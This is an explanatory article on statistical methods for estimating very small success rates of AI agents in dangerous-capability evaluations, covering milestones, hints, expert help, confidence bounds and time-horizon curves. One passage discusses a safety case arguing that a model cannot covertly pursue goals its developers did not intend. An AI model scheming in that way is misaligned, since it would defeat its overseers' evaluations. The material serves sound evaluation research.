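# Estimating very small task success rates from milestones, hints and expert help

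## The problem: every full attempt fails

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that repeatedly prompts the model and carries out the actions it chooses, such as running a command, writing a file or opening a web page. AI developers and government institutes test agents for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company network, setting up their own infrastructure or helping someone build a biological weapon. The evaluator gives the agent a task that tests one of these capabilities, often a safe stand-in for the real task, and checks whether it reaches the goal. The evaluator wants to know the end-to-end success rate, which is the probability that the agent completes the whole task, unaided, in one attempt from the start.

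Quite often every attempt fails, and the evaluator cannot tell from the results alone whether the success rate is one in fifty, one in a million or zero. Evaluators commonly respond by measuring partial progress (stages passed, hints needed, expert help received) and converting it into a probability of unaided success. These conversions all rest on assumptions, some of them strong.

### Why a rate of one in a thousand matters

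A success rate of 1 in 1,000 can matter when a task is dangerous, because one success may be enough to cause the harm. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that evaluators may find even a low probability of success unacceptable on such tasks.

People can also try more than once. A campaign is a series of many attempts at the same task by one agent or user. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,000, independently of the others, a campaign of 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. This calculation doesn't hold if the attempts aren't independent. For example, if the agent fails every time because it lacks the same piece of knowledge, more attempts won't help.

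The same arithmetic applies to single answers from a chatbot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses will almost never appear in a test of that size, but it will appear about a thousand times a day in a model that gives a billion responses daily.

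Small success rates can also grow quickly. Højmark and colleagues observe that in a task with many steps, a slight reduction in the error rate per step can raise overall success dramatically. In a task of 50 independent steps, for example, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 87% to 95% raises its overall success rate from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an abrupt change of this sort on Zero Energy. This is its hardest simulated company network to date and has no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

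Developers nonetheless cite failed attempts when they argue that a model is safe. In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm, whatever its aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the evidence is the model's performance on proxy tasks. The reviewers see an advantage in inability arguments, which avoid the harder problem of proving that a model's aims are good. But these arguments depend heavily on how failed tests are interpreted.

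### What zero successes in n runs show

Suppose the end-to-end success rate is p and the runs are independent. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, the evaluator looks for the rate at which an all-zero record would be a 5% event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

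p ≈ 3/n.

A 95% upper bound of 3/n means that any higher success rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, which would require a prior assumption about which rates are plausible.

Ten failed runs give an approximate upper bound on the success rate of 3/10, or 30%, at 95% confidence. The approximation is rough for so few runs, and the exact bound is 26%. A hundred failures lower the bound to about 3%, and a thousand to about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

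Drug safety researchers know this as the rule of three, and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule may overestimate how often an unobserved side effect occurs. Similarly, an agent with no chance of completing a task would still have a 95% upper bound of 26% on its success rate after ten failed runs. The bound depends only on the number of runs, so it would be the same for an agent that fell one command short each time and for one that never got started.

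The bound also accounts only for chance. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thorough their methods for detecting harm were. The second check also matters in agent testing, where ten failures may reflect poor tools, a tight spending limit, or safeguards that made the model refuse (AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests). The 3/n figure applies to the agent as tested, with that software and budget.

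### What direct testing costs

Even 100 full runs are too few to measure a success rate of 1 in 400. The chance that all of them fail is (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. In roughly another 20% of cases, exactly one run succeeds and the evaluator estimates 1%, four times the true rate. The estimate can never equal the true 0.25%, because 100 runs can only give 0%, 1%, 2% and so on.

On average, it takes 1/p runs to see one success, which is 400 here. An evaluator needs about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 40,000 to estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

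*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 leading models on long, harmless command-line tasks. The average run took 88.9 minutes and cost $10.8. At those rates, 1,200 runs would cost about $13,000 and take 74 days of agent time, though an evaluator could finish sooner by running many copies at once. Pushing the 95% bound down to 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 failed runs, which would cost over $3 million and take about fifty years of agent time for one model on one task.

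AISI's runs on cyber tasks cost a similar amount, around $10 on average and always under $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so for hard tasks even modest gains require exponentially larger budgets. A model that fails every run at one budget may therefore succeed in a few runs with four times the budget, and the evaluator has to pay for both more runs and longer ones.

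Actual tests are small by comparison. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for that model on Zero Energy, all successful. If all 12 had failed, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would have been 22%.

For single responses, some methods need fewer samples than plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of harmful output of around 1 in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would need about 30,000 harmless responses just to rule out such a rate. This method is much harder to apply to agent runs. Each run contains hundreds of responses, and the correction factors multiply from one response to the next, so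 a few runs soon dominate the estimate.

### Milestones, hints and expert help

Failed runs contain information that pass-or-fail scoring discards. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the 17 models had an average pass rate of 6.4%, and the best reached 28.3%. But the benchmark also gives partial credit for subtasks, and many of the failed runs made meaningful progress. How might an evaluator use this progress to estimate the end-to-end success rate?

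One harmless example comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had agents set up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent had to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Each of these is a milestone, a checkable intermediate result, and the stretch of work leading to it is a stage.

In an invented example, the agent manages the download in 1 run out of 2. With the software in place, it creates a wallet 1 time in 20, and with a wallet in place, it generates an address 1 time in 10. The product of these rates is 1/400, so 100 full runs would usually produce no successes. But an evaluator who runs each stage 100 times will see about 50, 5 and 10 successes, and can multiply the three measured rates to get a milestone estimate of the end-to-end success rate.

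To test the third stage on its own, the evaluator needs a wallet that the agent did not create in that run. The evaluator can set up a prepared state, a starting point at which the earlier stages already look complete. Evaluators often build it from a golden solution, a correct solution written by a human expert. The alternative is a resampled start, which the evaluator draws from the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage. The agent then starts from a state it could have reached itself, but this method requires that it has completed the previous stage in some runs.

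The evaluator can also help the agent through a stage instead of skipping it. One way is to give hints, which are pieces of information about the solution. Hints often become more specific in steps. For example, the evaluator might first tell the agent that wallet programs exist, then which one to install, then the exact command. Another way is expert best-of-N, in which the agent proposes N next actions at each step and a human expert picks one.

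Help of either kind can hide a task's difficulty. Suppose the wallet program works only with an unusual setting that the agent never thinks of. Finding that setting is a crux step, meaning one that depends on an insight the agent may lack and that accounts for most of the task's difficulty. A single hint about the setting might take the agent from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding, so an agent that needs only one hint could still have an unaided success rate close to zero.

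### The fallback sequence

Phuong and colleagues combined several of these measurements into a procedure with four steps, in which each step takes over where the one before it produced no usable estimate:

1. The evaluator runs the whole task several times and reports the fraction of successes. Højmark and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. For a rare success it is usually zero.
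2. If no full run succeeds, the evaluator runs each stage from a prepared state based on the golden solution and multiplies the success rates. This assumes that the agent can solve the task only by passing every milestone in the set order.
3. Where the agent cannot get through a stage, a human expert steps in. The evaluator samples N possible next actions, sorts them by the probability that the model assigns to them, and has the expert take the first one that looks like progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has needed, and a formula turns the position into bits of information and then into a probability.
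4. If that fails too, the evaluator takes the golden solution and computes the probability that the model would have written it.

Runs on the separate stages of a task can also all fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits "Implement paper", a task from the 2024 tests with four milestones. Two Gemini models each made ten unguided runs from the prepared state at the start of every stage, and all of them failed. From this, Phuong and colleagues derived an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 for one complete attempt, whereas forty failed full runs would give an upper bound of about 9%. The number of failures is the same in both cases, so the much tighter bound comes from the assumption that success requires passing all four milestones.

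The fourth step needs no successful attempts. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. The evaluator feeds the model the instructions, then the golden solution piece by piece with the computer's replies, and records the probability of each token in the expert's actions, including any written reasoning. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model would produce exactly this solution.

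That figure is only a lower bound on the end-to-end success rate, which is the total probability of all the runs that reach the goal. The golden solution is just one of those runs (so long as the computer gives the same replies each time). The agent could choose another program, type the commands in another order or word its reasoning differently, and still end up with a wallet. If a golden solution is 300 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 90%, the product is about 2 in 100 trillion, even if the agent sets up the wallet almost every time in its own words. Showing that an agent is *not* dangerous requires an upper bound, so the last step in the sequence is of little use for that purpose.

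Each fallback requires an extra assumption to produce an estimate. With milestones, the evaluator has to assume that the listed route is the only one and that prepared states resemble those the agent would reach by itself. With expert help, the evaluator has to know how to convert the amount of help an agent received into the success rate it would have had without help. Suppose one agent always downloads the wallet software, never creates a wallet, and generates an address nine times out of ten when given one. Another agent completes the whole task, but only after a hint. Neither has ever succeeded alone. When can an evaluator infer anything about the chance of unaided success from such partial progress?

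## Success as a product of stages

A milestone estimate multiplies the success rates of a task's stages, which is valid because of an identity in probability theory called the chain rule. Write M₁ for the event that a run passes the first milestone, M₂ for the second, and so on up to Mₙ. Then

P(M₁ and M₂ and … and Mₙ) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the success rate of one stage among runs that have passed all the earlier ones. If half of all runs pass the first stage, and a twentieth of those pass the second, then 1 run in 40 passes both. Multiplying by the rate for each later stage gives the whole formula.

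The stages don't have to be independent for the product to equal the success rate. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in half its runs. It passes each of two stages 90% of the time when it has understood the instructions and 10% of the time when it hasn't. Half of all runs pass the first stage. In most of these the agent has understood its instructions, so 82% of them also pass the second. The product of 50% and 82% is 41%, which is the true success rate (half of 81% plus half of 1%).

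Each stage's pass rate must be measured on runs that passed the earlier stages. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions half the time and otherwise passes both stages, so its true success rate is 50%. If the evaluator tests the second stage with a fresh agent, that agent also misreads the instructions half the time, and the estimate drops to 25%. Starting points that the evaluator sets up can make the estimate too low, as here, or too high.

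Højmark and colleagues condition each factor only on the milestone just before it. This gives the same result as conditioning on all the earlier milestones if an agent must pass the milestones in order.

### Routes the milestones leave out

The product of the stage probabilities is the probability of passing every milestone on the evaluator's list. It equals the end-to-end success rate only if every milestone is necessary, the order is fixed and no other route leads to the goal. The last milestone also has to be the goal itself, or the estimate will count runs that pass the last milestone but never reach the goal.

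Agents can easily break these conditions. In "Build product", another of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the agent is supposed to sign up for an online recipe service and then install Flask, a tool for building websites, but it can install Flask first. An agent may also skip an unnecessary milestone or get past one by luck. If a stage has 12 possible answers, an agent that failed every earlier stage will still guess the right one about 1 time in 12. Some agents use a method that the evaluator didn't foresee, such as working in marathons per hour on a problem whose milestone is a speed in kilometres per hour. Others make progress that the grader doesn't see, for example by forgetting to submit an intermediate result they have worked out.

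In all these cases the estimate comes out too low. Let R be the event that the grader credits a run with every milestone in order, and S the event that the run completes the task. R can't happen without S, because the last milestone is the goal. So

P(S) = P(R) + P(S without R)

The product of the true stage rates is P(R), which is lower than the true success rate by exactly the probability that the agent succeeds in some way the list doesn't cover.

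Suppose an agent's success rates on three stages are 20%, 25% and 20%, which multiply to 1%. If it also reaches the goal by an unlisted method in another 2% of runs, its true success rate is 3%, three times the estimate. Running each stage 10,000 times instead of 100 would reduce the random error but leave the estimate near 1%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39% at the estimated rate and 78% at the true rate.

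The estimate always equals the true rate times the share of successful runs that follow the listed route. Here that share is one third. An evaluator could measure it by examining successful full runs, but there are none when every run has failed. Højmark and colleagues, who used tasks that agents sometimes complete, found underestimates in practice.

The upper bound of 1 in 2,700 for "Implement paper" limits only how often an agent passes the four listed milestones in order. An agent with another way to finish the task could succeed more often than that.

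### Equal stages

If all n stages have the same success rate s, the chain rule reduces to

p = sⁿ

An agent that passes each stage 90% of the time completes ten stages in about 35% of runs and fifty in about 0.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the number of stages at which overall success falls to p as n = ln p / ln s, where s is the success rate per stage. For an overall rate of 50%, that is about 7 stages at s = 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The derivation assumes that s is constant, that stages are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake.

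Real stages rarely have equal success rates, and using the average rate for every stage makes the estimate too high. The stage rates in the invented wallet example were 1/2, 1/20 and 1/10, which average about 22%. Cubing that average gives about 1%, roughly four times the true product of 1/400. Unequal rates always cause an overestimate, because the arithmetic mean of unequal positive numbers is larger than their geometric mean.

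### A constant failure rate per minute

The equal-stage formula would be much more useful if an evaluator could tell from a task's length how many stages it has. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes something close to this, using data from METR, a research nonprofit that had run agents on 170 software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning tasks and estimated how long each takes a person. METR summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

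Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. It makes no difference how the evaluator divides the task, because a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

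This curve fitted the six agents Ord checked about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

If the rule held, an evaluator could measure an agent's half-life on short, harmless tasks and calculate its success rate on a long, dangerous task it has never completed. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a ten-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts.

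Other curves that fit the same data give very different estimates. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), in which the failure rate stays constant during a task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

This convinced Ord to give up the constant rate. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), explains, a falling rate means that agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the half-life formula implies, and worse on shorter ones. But Hamilton also found that METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour would have these success rates:

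| Curve | 10-hour task | 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 6% | 1 in 59,000 |
| Log-logistic, p = 1/(1 + t/h) | 9% | 1% |

All three curves pass through 50% at one hour, and the evaluator has little data on long tasks to choose between them. According to METR (2026), its suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

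### Does the failure rate fall within a task?

The apparent decline in the failure rate may come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of a task in the easy half of a test suite, and a constant 10% chance in the hard half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would give 25% for two-hour tasks. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that misreads its instructions. Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote that differences between tasks could have this effect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of constant rates can produce any log-logistic curve that is no steeper than the one in the table. So the shape of such a curve can't show that the failure rate falls within a task.

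Zhao instead used repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, succeeding twice at one task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate rises as a task goes on, the equally hard single task is less than twice as long. For GPT-5 it was 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, depending on which of METR's two data releases Zhao used. None of the models showed evidence of a falling rate, and the five most capable ones in the older release showed signs of a rising one. In the newer release, the signs of a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued, and METR's data can't confirm either.

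Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent. Across METR's whole suite, the time a task takes humans is still a good predictor of how difficult it is for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes with length.

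Sinha and colleagues tracked errors within a run by giving models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and having them keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the model's earlier answers. The planted mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering.

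Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that the formula sⁿ fitted better than the alternatives for 28 of 36 model and task combinations. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, so a good fit doesn't show that every step is equally reliable. Both studies used small artificial tasks and models that are now old.

Human time is also a poor guide to the number of stages. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks. In software engineering, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person under 5 minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take over 2 hours. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person about an hour need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

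Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than sⁿ. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the short tasks, and they predicted it would complete 33% of the long ones (30 minutes to 2 hours), but it completed 22%. Their prediction assumes that long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, although long tasks take people at least six times as long. With a factor of six, the prediction is 19%, slightly below the observed 22%.

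The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent errors at a constant rate as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and the evidence supports that description. An evaluator can compare results with the constant-rate formula but shouldn't rely on it to estimate the success rate on a task much longer than any the agent has completed.

### Tasks that divide into stages

The alternative is to measure the stages themselves, which works well on some tasks. It suits the Bitcoin wallet task because an agent can't generate an address without a wallet or create a wallet without some software, and it is hard to think of another route.

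Fixing several bugs in a program has no natural order. If an agent fixes five bugs in a random order, only 1 in 120 of its successful runs will match a preset order, and an evaluator who requires that order will get an estimate 120 times too low. The evaluator can avoid this by counting bugs, so that the milestones are "one bug fixed", "two bugs fixed" and so on, which every successful run passes in order. However, the agent will probably fix the easy bugs first, so a prepared state in which the hard ones are already fixed would make the remaining work look too easy.

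Open-ended products are harder to divide into milestones. One of METR's public tasks is to build a website for playing hex chess. An agent could write the rules of the game or the graphics first, and it could choose from many web frameworks. Milestones taken from one finished website would miss most other ways to build one. Phuong and colleagues had trouble defining milestones for a task in which the agent writes a computer worm that queries a language model, because the steps depend on how that model behaves.

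Sometimes the hardest part of a task is deciding what to do. In weapons research, for example, choosing the right experiment may be harder than carrying it out. Evaluators who want automatic grading often ask the agent to submit specific intermediate results. This reveals part of the plan that the agent would otherwise have to find itself, so the milestone estimate can be too high.

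## Error bars on a product of stage success rates

An evaluator estimates each stage's success rate from a limited number of runs, so each estimate has some sampling error, and multiplying the estimates combines these errors. The product is still usually closer to the true end-to-end success rate than the fraction of successes in the same number of full runs. To isolate sampling error, we assume for now that an agent can reach the goal only through the milestones and that prepared states resemble those it would reach by itself.

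### Why stages reduce sampling error

Write pᵢ for the true success rate of stage i, and p for the product of all these rates. The evaluator runs each stage n times, and all the runs are independent. The measured rate for stage i then equals pᵢ on average, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, and the milestone estimate equals p on average. The average square of a measured stage rate is

pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n = pᵢ² × [1 + (1 − pᵢ)/(n pᵢ)]

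For independent quantities, the average square of the product is the product of the average squares. Multiplying over all stages (the symbol ∏) and subtracting p² gives the exact variance of the milestone estimate:

p² × [∏(1 + (1 − pᵢ)/(n pᵢ)) − 1]

This is never larger than p(1 − p)/n, the variance of the success fraction in n full runs. To prove it, write xᵢ for (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, so that 1 + xᵢ = 1/pᵢ and the product of all the (1 + xᵢ) is 1/p. Dividing both variances by p² leaves

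- for stages, ∏(1 + xᵢ/n) − 1
- for full runs, [∏(1 + xᵢ) − 1]/n

Multiplying out either expression gives one term for every non-empty set of stages. For a set of m stages, the term is the product of their xᵢ, divided by nᵐ in the stage formula and by n in the full-run formula. Since nᵐ is at least n and no xᵢ is negative, each stage term is at most as large as the matching full-run term. The variances are equal only if n = 1 or if at most one stage has a success rate below 100%.

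Take two stages with success rates of 1/20 each and 100 runs per stage, so that p is 1/400 and each xᵢ is 19. The relative variance is 0.19 + 0.19 + 0.036 = 0.416 with stages and 0.19 + 0.19 + 3.61 = 3.99 with 100 full runs, which is about 9.6 times higher. The whole difference comes from the third term, which involves both stages. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points with stages and 0.50 with full runs, around a true rate of 0.25%. The chance of an estimate of zero is about 1% with stages and 78% with full runs.

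Højmark and colleagues prove the same inequality from a first-order variance formula, which keeps only the terms for single stages. In the example above, that formula gives a variance about 9% too low. The error is much larger with few runs. With four stages at 1/20 and ten runs at each, the exact variance is about nine times the first-order figure, though still far below that of ten full runs. The estimate is still unusable here, because about 97% of the time at least one stage has no successes, which makes the estimate zero.

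The gain comes from starting extra runs at the later stages, not from scoring milestones in ordinary full runs. If 5 of 100 full runs pass the first stage and 1 of those 5 passes the second, the product is 5/100 × 1/5 = 1/100, which is the fraction of runs that completed the task.

Extra starts cost money, so comparing the methods at equal n overstates the milestone method's advantage. In the two-stage example, the evaluator pays for 200 stage runs. If both stages cost the same and the evaluator stops each full run as soon as it fails, that budget would buy about 190 full runs instead of 100, and the variance advantage would shrink from 9.6 to about 5.

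Resampled starts can reduce the advantage further, because the second stage's runs then share a small set of starting points. Suppose 5 of 100 runs pass the first stage. Half of all successful runs leave the agent in a good position, from which it passes the second stage 10% of the time, and the other half leave it in a position from which it never passes. The five starting points may include too many good positions or too few, which roughly doubles the variance of the second stage's measured rate. Running the second stage more often from the same five points doesn't remove that error.

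### The delta method and its failure at zero

The variance formula contains the true rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. The usual solution is to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The delta method approximates the variance of a function of an estimate by treating the function as a straight line near the estimate. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so the variance of a stage's log rate is about (1 − pᵢ)/(n pᵢ). For a stage with kᵢ successes in n runs, the evaluator estimates this as 1/kᵢ − 1/n, then adds the estimates for all the stages.

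In the invented wallet example, the three stages had 50, 5 and 10 successes in 100 runs each. The variance of the logarithm of the estimated success rate is about 0.01 + 0.19 + 0.09 = 0.29, so the standard error is √0.29 ≈ 0.54. Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 1 in 400 by e^(1.96 × 0.54), or about 2.9, gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 1,150 to 1 in 139.

The stage with 5 successes contributes two thirds of the uncertainty, so an evaluator with 300 runs should put more of them there. The first-order variance is smallest when the number of runs at each stage is proportional to the square root of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, which here means about 36, 156 and 108 runs. This lowers the sum modestly, from 0.29 to 0.23, but the evaluator needs a rough idea of the rates beforehand.

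The method can't be used when a stage has no successes, because ln 0 is undefined and 1/kᵢ is infinite. A common fix is to add a small number of successes and failures to the counts at every stage, but the estimate then depends heavily on the number added. If an agent fails all ten runs at each of four stages, adding half a success and half a failure to each stage gives a product of 1 in 234,000, while adding one of each gives 1 in 21,000.

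### Ten failures at each of four stages

Two Gemini models actually produced that record on "Implement paper", the four-milestone task described earlier. Several methods can put an upper bound on the end-to-end success rate, and they give very different results from the same forty failures. All the bounds below are for a single attempt and use the same 97.5% level as Phuong and colleagues, which corresponds to the upper end of a 95% interval. The milestone estimate is 0.

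One method is to bound each stage's success rate and multiply the bounds. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives the exact upper bound for a stage with no successes in n runs as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error, here 2.5%. For ten failures in ten runs, the bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 30.8%. Multiplying four such bounds gives 0.9%, about 1 in 110.

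This product is not guaranteed to be a 97.5% upper bound. Each stage's bound can be too low with probability up to 2.5%, so all four are guaranteed to hold at once with probability only 0.975⁴, or about 90%. A Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee by splitting the permitted 2.5% error equally between the four stages, 0.625% each. This raises the per-stage bound to 39.8% and the product to 2.5%, or 1 in 40.

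The corrected bound is valid but wasteful. If all four stages really had success rates of 30.8%, the chance of forty failures would be 0.025⁴, about 4 in 10 million. The record is therefore strong evidence against rates that high at every stage at once, and multiplying separate bounds ignores this. A joint bound looks for the largest product of rates under which forty failures would still happen at least 2.5% of the time:

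(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰ ≥ 0.025

The product of the four rates is largest when they are all equal, at 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.81% each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also use 8.81% when they reanalyse the record. The product of four such rates is about 1 in 16,600, roughly 1/400 of the Bonferroni product.

### Buehler's limits

The joint bound is a special case of a method from reliability engineering. Buehler studied one-sided limits for the product of two small probabilities in *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters* (1957). Many limits are reasonable, but the solution is unique once the statistician fixes a set of inequalities between the limits for different results and asks for the shortest intervals that satisfy them.

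Applied to an agent's stages, the method has three steps:

1. Before testing, the evaluator ranks all possible records by how strongly they suggest that the agent can do the task.
2. For every combination of stage rates, the evaluator calculates the probability of a record that ranks no higher than the observed one, and discards the combination if this probability is 2.5% or less.
3. The upper limit is the largest product among the remaining combinations.

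The upper limit is at or above the true rate in at least 97.5% of repetitions, whatever the true stage rates are. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, proves the corresponding result for lower limits, and also proves that no other limit that respects the same ranking is tighter.

The upper limit depends heavily on how the evaluator ranks the possible records. If the evaluator ranks them by total number of successes, the all-zero record is alone at the bottom and its limit is 1 in 16,600. If the evaluator ranks them by the milestone estimate, every record with an empty stage has an estimate of 0, so the all-zero record ties with one in which the agent passes three stages ten times out of ten and never passes the fourth. An agent with rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 30.8% produces a record with an empty stage 2.5% of the time, so the limit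 is 30.8%, the same as for ten failed full runs. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses the ranking before seeing the results.

Lloyd and Kabaila (2010), in *Letter to the Editor*, write that the method was almost unknown outside reliability research for over 40 years and that its limits are exact and fairly easy to compute. The method usually either loses some precision in large samples or gives limits that don't nest, so a 99% limit can be tighter than a 95% one.

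When there is no formula for the upper limit, an evaluator who searches numerically for the largest product and stops too early reports a limit that is too low, understating the danger. Li gives an example of the corresponding error in a lower limit on the reliability of a two-part machine. With 6 tests of one part and 8 of the other, all successful, the true 90% limit is 0.681, but a valid candidate from a search gives 0.7225. A procedure that reports such values can have a real confidence level below 89%. The product of separate limits is 0.511 and the Bonferroni version is 0.417, so the joint method is again much more precise.

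### Beta posteriors and the uniform prior

Phuong and colleagues instead used a Bayesian method with a uniform prior for each stage, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before testing. After k successes in n runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. To combine the stages, an evaluator can draw one rate from each stage's posterior, multiply the draws, repeat this many times and report the value that 97.5% of the products fall below. Bache took a similar approach to data from anti-submarine warfare exercises in *Approximate Confidence Limits for a Product of Independent Positive Random Variables*, but used an approximation instead of repeated draws.

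With a uniform prior, the posterior for each stage after ten failures is Beta(1, 11). Its 97.5% point is 28.5%, close to the exact bound of 30.8%. The prior lowers this bound as much as one more failed run would. The 97.5% point of the product is about 1 in 2,700, in line with the published bound. This is much lower than 28.5% to the fourth power because four draws are rarely all high together.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a figure of this kind describes which rates are plausible given the prior. It isn't a confidence bound, because it doesn't limit how often the procedure errs for an agent with a particular set of rates. For this record it happens to be more cautious than the joint bound, but other priors give other answers. Højmark and colleagues use the plain product of the measured rates, which matches the Bayesian mean when both parameters of the prior are 0 instead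 of 1. As the parameters approach 0, the bound for an all-zero record does too.

The uniform prior is a strong assumption about the product of several stages, even though it looks neutral for a single stage. Each additional stage halves the end-to-end rate, on average, before the evaluator has run anything. With no tests, the 97.5% upper bound is 34% for four stages, 1 in 121 for ten, and about 1 in 200,000 for twenty. An evaluator could therefore get a reassuringly low bound by listing many milestones and never running the agent.

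Suppose the evaluator of "Implement paper" had split each of its four stages in half and run each half five times, again with forty failures. The Bayesian bound would fall from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 800,000. The split would lower the joint bound similarly, although that bound is still 100% when there are no tests. Both reductions would be correct if the eight halves were separate obstacles with independent chances of failure, but we can't tell from an all-zero record whether they are.

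### When one cause decides every stage

All the methods above multiply the success rates of stages that the evaluator tested separately. As the example of the agent that misreads its instructions showed, this can go wrong when one cause affects several stages. Suppose an agent understands its instructions in 8.8% of runs, passing every stage in those runs and failing every stage in the rest. Its success rate at each stage is 8.8% when it starts from a prepared state, and there is a 2.5% chance that forty such runs all fail. Even if the evaluator knew the stage rates exactly, the milestone estimate would be 1 in 16,600, while the true end-to-end rate is 8.8%, or 1 in 11. Resampled starts would reveal the problem, but there are none to use if the agent never passes the first stage.

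Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, worked out how much an evaluator can claim without assuming that components fail independently. They studied protection software for nuclear power stations, where engineers sometimes have only one component available to test at a time. Different programs often fail on the same inputs, for example because of a flaw in a shared specification, so multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how often the whole system fails. The result applies to agents if "component fails" is replaced with "agent passes the stage" and "system fails" with "agent completes the task".

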